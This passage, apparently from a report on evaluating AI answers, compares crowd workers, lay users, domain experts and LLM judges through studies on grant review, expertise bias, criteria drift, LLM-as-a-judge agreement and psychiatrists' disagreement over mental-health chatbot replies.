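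The researchers followed one of these runs in detail. It began with ten relevant documents and five misleading ones.

| Step | What the crowd passed on |
|---|---|
| Choose documents | Seven of the ten relevant documents, and two misleading ones |
| Extract facts | About half of the important facts |
| Arrange facts by place | Eight possible targets, three of them from misleading documents |

Two of the three lost documents referred to terrorists only by false names. Another document revealed who they were, but the workers who rejected these two had not seen it. Workers also made new mistakes. One considered the stock exchange unlikely because the material rarely mentioned it, again treating frequency as evidence. Later workers corrected some early mistakes by removing irrelevant material, but they could not restore a document that nobody had passed on to them.

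An expert who saw only the final answer would have a similar problem. She might reject North Bergen because the explosive had left there before the day of the attack, but she would have to search the discarded documents to find what was missing. In *CrowdIA*, Li and colleagues suggest that an expert could identify the step that went wrong and send it back with instructions, though they did not test this. Giving the first workers a list of the terrorists' false names might save her more time.

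Early steps also need to be lenient because, as in the satellite search, missing something is worse than doing a little extra checking. In the CrowdIA trial, workers rated six doubtful documents from 0 to 100 for relevance, and three of them were relevant. A cut-off anywhere from 30 to 60 kept all three, along with one irrelevant document. Raising it to 75 would have lost two of the relevant ones and still kept the irrelevant one.

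### Why explanations take longer to check

Being lenient takes much more of experts' time when they have to check explanations rather than photographs. In the photograph search, the roughly 41 extra checks for each additional target took about 20 minutes. If a detective needed half an hour per lead, the same number of checks would take more than 20 hours.

A crowd worker might suggest that El Paso gained jobs because of a new hospital. To decide whether this is plausible, the analyst needs to know whether a building project could employ enough people to change a whole city's job figures. She also needs evidence that the work began before the jobs appeared. Even then, something else may have caused most of the increase. And if she had already thought of the hospital, even a correct suggestion tells her nothing new.

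She can't investigate every suggestion this thoroughly, so she is likely to begin with those that sound plausible. This favors explanations that fit what she already knows. An unfamiliar one takes more reading before she can tell whether it makes sense, and she may reject a good idea simply because her time is limited. Researchers have looked for the same tendency among experts who review grant applications and judge innovation contests.

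She is also unlikely to discover her mistake. If an expert wrongly excludes a cell on a map, someone may later find the place there. But if a detective decides that a paint database isn't worth searching, the case stays unsolved, just as it would have if the search had been useless.

Written objections to AI answers can be just as hard to check. Suppose a clinic asks a chatbot why more patients are missing appointments, and the chatbot attributes this to forgetfulness and recommends text reminders. Of 20 lay raters, 12 object that the answer is too general, seven say reminders would annoy people, and one points out that the last bus now leaves before the evening appointments end. Software that sorts objections by popularity would rank the bus objection last. A doctor who drives to work might find it far-fetched, although she could check in half an hour whether evening patients began missing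 appointments when the bus timetable changed.

Grouping the duplicates would leave her with only three objections, so she could read them all without filtering out the unpopular ones. She should also record whether she has disproved an objection or only thinks it unlikely. Otherwise, someone could later count the bus as a false alarm when it was the reason patients stopped coming.

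## Grant review, innovation contests and Galaxy Zoo: when expertise narrows judgement

The doctor who dismisses the complaint about the last bus may be short of time. But her experience could also mislead her, if years of seeing patients forget appointments have made other explanations seem far-fetched. Research outside AI bears on this second possibility, though most of it compares people who know a field well with people who know it less well. The innovation contests and the astronomical discovery described below are the only cases in which outsiders explored and specialists verified.

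### Reviewers and unfamiliar research

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school to turn a real grant competition into an experiment. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom worked on those diseases, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them. Random assignment gave specialists and non-specialists the same mix of proposals, so a consistent gap between their scores must come from the reviewers.

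A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard subject terms that libraries use to index medical papers. The researchers measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's terms with those of the reviewer's publications. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with three terms has three pairs, so if two are new, its novelty is two thirds.

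Reviewers scored proposals closest to their own work about one point lower than proposals furthest from it. Very novel proposals also scored lower. A straight-line estimate of the gap between the least and most novel proposals is 2.7 points, but most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth. Among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The novelty result is less certain than the closeness result because nobody can assign novelty at random. The researchers had to adjust for differences such as a proposal's length and its author's publication record, and they had that information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores.

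Boudreau and colleagues tested whether the two results are connected, so that the people who know a field best are hardest on new ideas. They found no sign that close reviewers penalised novelty more than distant ones did. If the same holds for objections to AI answers, sending a strange objection to an expert from a neighbouring field would not remove the disadvantage of being strange.

The lower scores may also have been deserved. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more flaws, and they found signs that these experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. Very novel research may also fail more often. Nobody knew the true quality of the proposals, so the experiment shows that scores depend heavily on who reviews, but not which reviewers were right. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest experts' scores moved each one an average of 32 places from its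 position in the full panel's ranking. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places on average.

Reviewers can also favour work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Li, who found that committees at the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to fund proposals that cited committee members. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together. Neither study included lay people.

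### Knowledge as a fixed view

In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) used word puzzles to test whether knowledge can stop people from finding an answer. Each puzzle has three words, and the solver must find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

Some puzzles began with a word that suggests baseball. Given "plate", "broken" and "rest", a baseball fan thinks of "home plate", and "home" is correct. But if the third word is "shot", the answer is "glass" and "home" is wrong. The words appeared one at a time, so solvers had several seconds to settle on "home" before they saw "shot". Wiley gave the puzzles to 24 psychology students, split into two equal groups by their scores on a baseball quiz.

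| Puzzle | Solved by students who knew little about baseball | Solved by students who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| No link to baseball | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball word is correct | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball word is a trap | 40% | 15% |

Both groups were equally good at ordinary puzzles, but the more knowledgeable students did much worse on the traps. Each student saw only five traps, so the last row amounts to about 24 correct answers out of 60 for the less knowledgeable group and nine for the more knowledgeable one. The "experts" were undergraduates who had answered at least 15 of 45 quiz questions correctly, and had far less training than a doctor. A later article, *Expertise as mental set* (1998), reports three experiments of this kind and attributes the effect to knowledge confining people's search to an area that does not contain the solution.

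Wiley and Jolly (2003) review this work in *When two heads are better than one expert* and write that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge did not reduce the effect, and that taking a break helped only the novices. Hints about the solution helped the knowledgeable solvers. Asking expert reviewers to keep an open mind may therefore achieve little, but a specific objection from someone else might help them as a hint would.

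Wiley and Jolly then had students solve the puzzles in pairs. Pairs with one knowledgeable partner and one novice solved about eight of ten trap puzzles. Pairs of novices and pairs of knowledgeable students each solved about six. Each partner in the mixed pairs contributed about half of the correct answers, so the novices were not simply supplying them. Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing the baseball word aloud helped the mixed pairs recognise it as a dead end.

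There were only seven pairs of each kind, and the gap between the mixed pairs and the knowledgeable pairs could be due to chance. Wiley and Jolly also argue that the mixed pairs did better than the partners would have done separately, but they took the solo figures from earlier experiments. The pairs also solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles, while Wiley's solo students in 1997 solved half, so the pairs may have had other advantages, such as more time.

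Answers to word puzzles are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can see that "glass" fits once a partner says it. When an objection takes longer to check, the expert may reject it because of the same habit of thought that hid the problem from her.

### Who wins contests outside their own field

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 research problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone may submit a solution. The companies' own laboratories had already tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. A company pays a prize, about $30,000 on average, if a submission meets requirements it has set in advance. Companies declared 49 of the problems solved, which suggests that outsiders found solutions the insiders had missed.

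The researchers surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Those who rated it as more distant were slightly more likely to have won, with each step up the scale raising the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%. When the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was about as large but could have been due to chance.

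These outsiders were rarely lay people. About 65% had a doctorate and another 19% some other advanced degree. The average distance was only 2.9, so the typical entrant was working fairly close to their own field. In one case, a company could not explain a change its scientists had seen in a toxicology study. A specialist in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. Nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions.

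The contests therefore show the value of a second kind of expertise, which most lay raters don't have. A patient reading an AI answer about a medicine can't offer a rival scientific method, but she may know how it feels to take the medicine every day, which her doctor may not know.

Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some point, greater distance from a problem would reduce the chance of success. People who felt hopelessly far from a problem probably never entered. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* concludes from earlier research that both insiders and outsiders can supply creative ideas, and that the role of distance is unclear.

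The problems attracted about ten submissions each, or roughly 1,640 in total, and only 75 of these, under 5%, won prizes. The entrants were highly educated and spent an average of 43 hours on a submission. A crowd worker who spends three minutes on an objection will probably be right less often than they were.

### The object beside the galaxy

The Galaxy Zoo website asked volunteers to sort galaxies by shape. More than 100,000 people classified almost 900,000 objects in images from a large sky survey. In 2007 one of them, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange cloud next to a spiral galaxy. She had been concentrating on the galaxy, according to *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space Science* (2011). *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a review of the project, reports that other volunteers had already seen the cloud but that van Arkel was the first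 to ask about it.

The cloud she asked about could have been a fault in the image, or something much nearer or further away than the galaxy. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe how astronomers investigated it by taking deeper images and spectra from January 2008. A spectrum shows how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. The spectra indicated that the cloud and the galaxy were moving away from Earth at nearly the same speed, so they were probably neighbours and not just in the same line of sight. The spectra also showed that intense radiation had stripped electrons from the gas in the cloud. The obvious source would be a quasar, an extremely bright region around a black hole at the centre of a galaxy, but the astronomers found no sign of one when they looked at this galaxy with an X-ray telescope.

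Two explanations remained. Either dust hid the quasar from Earth but not from the cloud, or the quasar had faded within the past 100,000 years and the cloud was still lit by its earlier light. Lintott and colleagues argued for the second. Keel, Lintott and colleagues (2012) later reported Hubble Space Telescope observations of the cloud in *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar*. Van Arkel is an author of both papers.

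The astronomers might not have looked at the cloud if van Arkel hadn't asked about it, even though the survey's own measurements already showed that it was unusual, with nearly all its light in one of five colour bands. The cloud would then have remained unexplained without the telescope observations. Other volunteers had seen it and said nothing. Similarly, if an AI developer gives raters a form with only a score to fill in, some of them will notice a fault and not report it.

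The discovery shows that a lay person's question can be valuable, but not how many questions astronomers must answer to find a valuable one. When a volunteer asks about a smudge that turns out to be a satellite trail, nobody writes a paper about it. Users' reports of harm from AI systems have the same problem, since the reports that become known are mostly those that turned out to be right.

### When the experts' answer key is incomplete

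To learn how often unusual judgements are right, researchers often check them against experts' labels. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) examines how good such labels are. Its method, CrowdTruth, treats disagreement among crowd workers as information about how ambiguous an item is, rather than simply discarding the minority view.

The researchers compared crowds with experts on three tasks. Medical students and crowd workers decided which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms, such as a drug treating a disease. Linguists and crowd workers marked the words in news sentences that referred to events. Crowd workers also listened to recordings and described them with keywords, which the researchers compared with the uploaders' keywords. The researchers accepted a label when the crowd and the experts agreed, and one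 researcher decided who was right when they disagreed.

On the medical and news tasks, the crowd's combined labels were about as accurate as the experts'. On the sound task, the crowd supplied 73% of the keywords the researchers accepted, and the uploaders supplied less than a third.

Some of the experts' labels were wrong. One sentence linked a live polio vaccine to occasional cases of paralytic polio, but the expert had labelled it as a statement that the vaccine treats the disease. Few crowd workers agreed. In a news sentence about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the linguists had not marked "invasion" as an event, although many crowd workers had. A researcher who used the experts' labels as the answer key would have marked the crowd wrong both times.

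How the crowd's answers were combined also mattered. On the news task, majority voting found only 38% of the events. Accepting words that even a small minority had marked, which is close to the one-yes rule, raised this to 93%, and about 98% of the accepted words were correct under both rules. On the medical task, where the possible answers were more clearly defined, requiring much more agreement worked best. The researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing which worked best, so a new project should expect somewhat worse results.

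The study may make the crowd look better than it was. The medical "experts" were still students, and a single researcher settled each disagreement. The researchers also judged sounds leniently. They accepted both "balloon popping" and "gunshot" for the same recording because either could reasonably describe it, and they rejected none of the crowd's keywords. Any error that the crowd and experts shared would have passed as correct. The expert labels were incomplete, but the estimate of how incomplete relies on the judgement of the researcher who corrected them.

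### When an expert's quick verdict deserves trust

This does not mean that experts should defer to objectors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, set two conditions for trusting it: the field must have regular patterns that a person could learn, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events generally do not. Confidence is not enough, because people can feel confident when neither condition is met.

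By this test, a professional can deserve trust on one question and not on another. A hospital pharmacist has seen thousands of doses and hears when one is wrong, so her quick rejection of a complaint about a standard dose is probably sound. She may have much less experience of what patients do after reading a chatbot's advice at home. Feedback is also poor where experts work from different theories, as psychiatrists often do, and each can explain a bad outcome with their own theory.

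Reviewers usually get the least feedback on their rejections. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down, so a reviewer who wrongly rejected one of the abandoned projects will never see it succeed.

### The price of a rare correct objection

Even a perfectly fair expert has to consider the base rate, the share of unusual objections that are right. Suppose it is 2% and each check takes ten minutes. She must then check 50 objections on average to find one that is right, which takes about 8.3 hours. At $125 an hour, the lower attorney rate used earlier, finding each valid objection costs about $1,040.

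| Share of objections that are right | Checks per find | Expert hours per find | Cost at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 16.7 | $2,080 |
| 2% | 50 | 8.3 | $1,040 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.3 | $420 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.7 | $210 |

These figures hold only if she recognises every correct objection. If her training leads her to reject half of them, each find takes twice as many expert hours. In general, the expert hours per find are t / (60 × p × r), where t is the minutes per check, p is the share of objections that are right, and r is the chance that she recognises a right one.

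A low base rate also leads experts to stop looking. If only 2% of objections are right, there is about a two-in-three chance that the first 20 she checks will all be wrong, and a 13% chance that the first 100 will be. After 100 wrong objections, she has spent almost 17 hours and has good reason to think such objections are worthless. If she rejected every one unread, she would be right 98% of the time but would catch none of the real faults.

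Whether eight hours per find is worth spending depends first on what else the expert could do with the time. In the earlier budget example, an expert reading AI answers found a serious fault every two hours, so she would find about four in the time it takes to confirm one unusual objection. Checking objections is a better use of her time only if it reveals faults she would not notice by reading, and those faults matter more than the four she gives up. Many correct objections to minor points of style would not pass this test.

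The fault must also be fixable. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to thousands of people and the developer can correct it, $1,040 is cheap. The money is probably wasted if the fault affects one unusual question or the developer already knows about it.

Finally, the expert must be able to settle an objection in ten minutes. The astronomers needed months and several telescopes to explain van Arkel's cloud, and they could not have done the same for every smudge. In a quick first check, the expert can only decide which objections deserve a longer one. An objection qualifies if she can't rule it out, even if she doesn't believe it. Her checks would be shorter if raters were asked to give a reason and something she can look up, such as the bus timetable.

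## Nutrition and maths tutoring: experts, users and models write the criteria for AI answers

An expert who checks objections one at a time has to repeat the work for every new answer. If she instead writes a list of evaluation criteria once, a model can score thousands of answers against it. Scorers tend to miss faults that aren't on the list, so it matters who writes it and whether they read some answers first.

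Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, asked dietitians, maths teachers, lay users and language models to write criteria for AI answers to the same questions. They derived a workflow from the differences, in which each group acts at a different stage. The first version of the paper is from October 2024 and the final one from 2026. This small interview study compares the groups' criteria, but it doesn't test the workflow or whether one group's criteria lead to more reliable scores than another's.

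### One breakfast question

Five registered dietitians, with about nine years of experience on average, and five maths teachers, with about eight, took part. The ten lay users had all seen a dietitian or had help from a tutor or similar, so they resembled the people who might use a chatbot for nutrition or maths help. In a 90-minute interview, each person worked through three prompts from one field. They first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three answers and added or revised criteria. The researchers had generated the answers in August 2024 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini. Five language models went through the same two steps as the participants.

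One prompt came from someone who wanted to eat less added sugar and refined carbohydrate, and more fibre, to manage their blood sugar. They needed a quick breakfast and were considering a sweet cinnamon cereal. They asked why it was a good or bad choice, and about any health benefits, allergens, dietary restrictions or substitutes.

The dietitians set numerical thresholds. One required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. Another wanted breakfasts with at least 8 grams of protein. The lay users were less exact. One asked for high-fibre foods, one for a full list of ingredients, and one for price comparisons. The models mostly turned the prompt into a checklist, with criteria such as "Explanation includes potential cereal substitutions".

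Anyone with the nutrition label can apply the dietitian's thresholds. The model's criterion would pass an answer that swapped one sugary cereal for another. However, the models had only one short instruction and might have done better with more guidance. The request for prices is also useful, because a healthier cereal doesn't help someone who can't afford it, and a dietitian concentrating on nutrients could easily forget cost.

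Lay users sometimes noticed substantive errors too. In one maths prompt, two cars drive towards each other on a 120-mile road at 40 and 60 miles an hour, and the student must find where they meet. The student had set the two distances equal and stopped at a time of two thirds of an hour. (The cars close the gap at 100 miles an hour, so they meet after 1.2 hours, 48 miles from the slower car's starting point.) A teacher wanted the AI's answer to explain why the speeds add together, while a lay user wanted it to explain that the student still has to find the place after finding the time.

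### What each group wrote about

These are some of the nutrition results, as the average number of criteria per person or model before and after reading the answers.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet safety | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
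| Understandable answer | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| All 17 topics added up | 22.4, then 25.6 | 19.2, then 14.0 | 27.2, then 23.4 |

The second number counts new and revised criteria, so a fall doesn't mean that a group had abandoned its earlier ones.

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts supply specialist knowledge, lay users care more about how an answer presents it, and models check that the answer does what the prompt asked. Their counts only partly support this. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable or how it looked. But only about three of the lay users' 19 criteria concerned clarity or format. Nearly all the rest were about content, and the lay users wrote slightly more criteria on dietary information than the dietitians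 did.

After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria on understandability as the lay users did. In maths, the lay users still wrote more, averaging 2.8 criteria on understandability and formatting to the teachers' 2.0. Each group had only five people, so these averages are easily skewed. The dietitians' average of 4.2 means 21 criteria, and one or two of them could have written most of these.

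Some of the paper's other general statements also fit the counts poorly. The first version reported that lay users in maths put particular emphasis on hints, but in the final version teachers and lay users have the same averages for hints, 0.8 before and 1.6 after. The final version also states that every group wrote a similar number of criteria in both rounds, but the lay users' total in nutrition fell by 27% and the models' total in maths by 32%.

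The experts' clearest advantage is that their criteria are more specific, which the counts don't show. A request for "other cereal solutions" and a rule with three nutritional thresholds each count as one criterion, though the rule is far more useful to whoever scores the answer.

The most worrying gap is in diet safety, on which lay users wrote no criteria in either round. One prompt came from a 35-year-old man who weighed 230 pounds, went to the gym every day, and asked which diets to consider for losing weight. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which alternates between eating more and less carbohydrate. In response, a dietitian wrote a criterion that excluded both. Lay users asked for a calorie threshold and an explanation of which diets reduce weight and which build muscle. One also liked the practical tips for following a diet.

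One model-written criterion said that answers should avoid "overly restrictive or fad diets", yet the models didn't flag this answer. Such a general criterion leaves the scorer to decide what counts as a fad. A workflow that sent experts only the answers lay users had marked as unsafe would probably have missed this answer too.

The dietitian may have been too strict. Szymanski and colleagues call the two diets potentially harmful, but their study wasn't designed to establish which criteria were right. The lay users had also considered health, averaging 2.2 criteria on considerations such as blood sugar before they read the answers, compared with the dietitians' 1.8.

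### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* to describe how people's standards change as they read more answers. They watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building software with language models, write criteria for a simple task. GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, and the practitioners marked its answers good or bad.

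Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Suppose 100 answers each contain three items, and 30 of the answers include one item that isn't a proper noun. Under the first rule 70 answers pass, and under the second all 100 do. A manager who compared the two pass rates would think the model had improved, even though its answers hadn't changed. People are more likely to get used to common faults, so drift can hide the faults that affect the most users.

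Trying to be consistent can also cause problems. One practitioner twice marked an answer as bad only because they had failed similar ones earlier.

Drift isn't always a mistake. The two practitioners who graded some answers before writing criteria both found this useful, and another wished the software had made everyone read at least 20 answers first. Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade answers but must grade answers to discover their criteria, and that more time would not end this cycle. For example, the dietitian who ruled out carb cycling could hardly have listed every unsuitable diet in advance.

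### Convergence

Szymanski and colleagues also found drift, and found that the groups' criteria became more alike. After reading the answers, dietitians, teachers, lay users and models all added criteria for things the answers already contained. After one answer opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should give its verdict "right away". Other experts added criteria for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that had them. One dietitian had required the sugar content from the start, whereas a model added a similar criterion only after an answer had mentioned it.

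The researchers attribute this to belief updating, in which people who read the same text adjust their views in the same direction. Another explanation is that the dietitians had already covered nutrition and moved on to what was left. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody wrote criteria a second time without seeing the answers.

If the first explanation is right, agreement among the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone relied on the same three answers, much as the workers in the satellite search relied on the same drawing. Criteria based on an answer's strengths also don't reveal its omissions. Before reading any answers, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, such as asking the man how much weight he wanted to lose and by when. After reading the answers, they added an average of only 0.6. They might not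 have thought of some of those questions if they had read the answers first.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds and explained their scores differently even when they all gave the same one. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions.

A developer can limit these problems by keeping the list that experts wrote before reading any answers, and labelling later changes. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people regrade earlier answers whenever they change a criterion, which would keep them from mistaking a more lenient criterion for better answers. The developer should also test the revised list on new answers, since criteria that people wrote in response to three answers may not suit others.

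### The proposed workflow

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts first write detailed criteria from professional knowledge, looking only at the prompt. At this stage, models also draft simple checks that an answer covers everything in the prompt, and help people turn vague wishes into statements that a scorer can mark true or false. The models are given no answers, because they tend to copy criteria from any answers they are given.

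Lay users join once there are answers to read, and add criteria on clarity, layout and tone. Developers often test a product with users anyway, so this costs little extra. If the budget allows, the experts also return and take their time looking for errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores. An LLM judge can then apply the finished list of criteria to many answers.

Unlike in expert-led crowdsourcing, experts here do much of the exploration by imagining in advance how an answer could go wrong, and the LLM judge can take over routine verification. Lay users explore only how the answer is presented.

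Some of the criteria in the study conflicted, and Szymanski and colleagues don't specify who decides between them when that happens. One of the maths prompts came from a student who was stuck on an equation and wanted hints without the answer. After reading the chatbots' replies, a teacher wrote that a response should stop after the first step, while a model wrote that it should break down the next steps. A judge that used the model's criterion could reward a chatbot for revealing too much of the solution.

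The counts also suggest changes to the plan. Lay users in nutrition wrote more criteria before reading the answers than afterwards, and most of those were about content. Inviting them only later, to comment on presentation, could lose ideas like the price comparison. Dietitians wrote ten of their 16 criteria on diet safety after reading the answers, so where bad advice could injure someone, they should be asked for criteria again at that stage, whatever the budget.

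### Evidence from practice

The workflow was still untested in practice when Szymanski and colleagues published the final version. *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise* (Szymanski, 2025) set out plans to develop such a framework, try it in fields such as health care and education, and build a tool that alerts developers when an answer needs an expert. It reports no results from the framework or the tool.

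Shankar and colleagues measured how many bad outputs a list of criteria catches, though without lay users or outside experts. They compared an automatic system that writes its own criteria with one that lets a person edit them first. On 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad, the edited list caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, while the automatic list caught 49% with nine checks. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well, each catching a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose the criteria and also decided which outputs were bad, which gave the edited list an advantage.

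*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field trial. It followed a university team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 as the team built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team worked in almost the reverse order of the staged workflow, which it did not use. The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, and teaching experts then revised them in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each.

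The experts made the wording of the criteria more descriptive but changed little of substance. Some kept forgetting whether they were supposed to judge the chatbot or the criteria. They also couldn't immediately see how a new wording would change the LLM judge's scores, and one expert thought that seeing this would have helped. Starting from someone else's list may also have limited them, although the study had no comparison group that wrote criteria from scratch.

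The experts then tried to score whole conversations, giving a rating and a reason for each criterion that applied. This was so tedious that the developers, who had no training in teaching, took over most of the verification, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

The developers also considered dropping a criterion if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. That would be risky in a safety test, because a chatbot might avoid recommending dangerous diets in 99 answers out of 100, and a developer who had dropped that criterion would miss the answer that did recommend one.

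### Whose judgement an LLM judge resembles

In the last stage of the workflow, a model applies the criteria, so it matters whether its verdicts resemble those of experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of experts and lay users in dietetics and mental health. For 25 prompts in each field, the judges chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. The researchers also ran GPT-4 with an instruction to judge as an expert in the field.

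| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 judging "as an expert", and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 judging "as an expert", and lay users | 76% | 76% |

Agreement of 60% is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Even experts disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the choices, so no judge could match all of them. GPT-4 agreed with lay users more often than the experts agreed with one another. Telling it to judge as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by only four percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

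A developer who used this judge in place of experts would therefore have got something closer to a lay opinion. Adding the judge to a group of lay raters might also add few new objections. However, the figures don't show how often lay users and experts agreed with each other. When there are only two options and the judge agrees with one group 80% of the time and the other 64%, the groups could agree with each other anywhere from 44% to 84% of the time. The figures also don't show who was right, since an expert may prefer the more precise answer while a patient may prefer the one she can follow.

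All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer judges may be closer to experts or further away. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined how verdicts changed when one version of a judge replaced another. The size and direction of the change differed between written proposals and code reviews, and switching to a different family of models was at least as disruptive as switching versions. A new judge can thus shift the scores even when the answers and criteria stay the same. To detect this, a developer could have every new judge first score the same set of answers that experts have already judged.

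## Mental-health replies: crowd workers, trained listeners and psychiatrists who disagree

A developer who tests a new LLM judge against experts' scores treats those scores as a fixed standard. Expert-led crowdsourcing also gives an expert the final decision on each flag. Both methods are less reliable if another, equally qualified expert would have decided differently. This is likely in mental health, where no laboratory test can show whether a chatbot gave a distressed person good advice. The studies below compare experts with one another or with lay people, but none tests a workflow in which lay raters flag replies and experts check the flags.

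### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, designed around ten risks, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

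The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had written a reply, and scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help.

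The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, below the common 0.40 cutoff for poor agreement. The three evaluators of cancer advice in the background section agreed about as poorly, so psychiatry may not be unusual.

| Factor | Psychiatrist A, mean score | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
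|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Severity of harm (5 = no harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Psychiatrists A and C differed by an average of 1.69 points on boundaries, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha also falls below zero when raters use different parts of the scale. If two raters gave every reply a 4 and the third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater ranked the replies in the opposite order to another. Something similar happened here, since C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

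The researchers also measured the average distance between a reply's three scores and their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.67. This measure averaged 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for replies about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe these as the topics that divided the psychiatrists most, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed considerably across topics.

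### Three outlooks on one reply

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that the three had different ideas of what a good reply does. Suppose a man writes that he has seen no point in anything since he lost his job. The chatbot answers in two stiff sentences, giving him a crisis line number and telling him to see a doctor. It doesn't mention that it is an AI.

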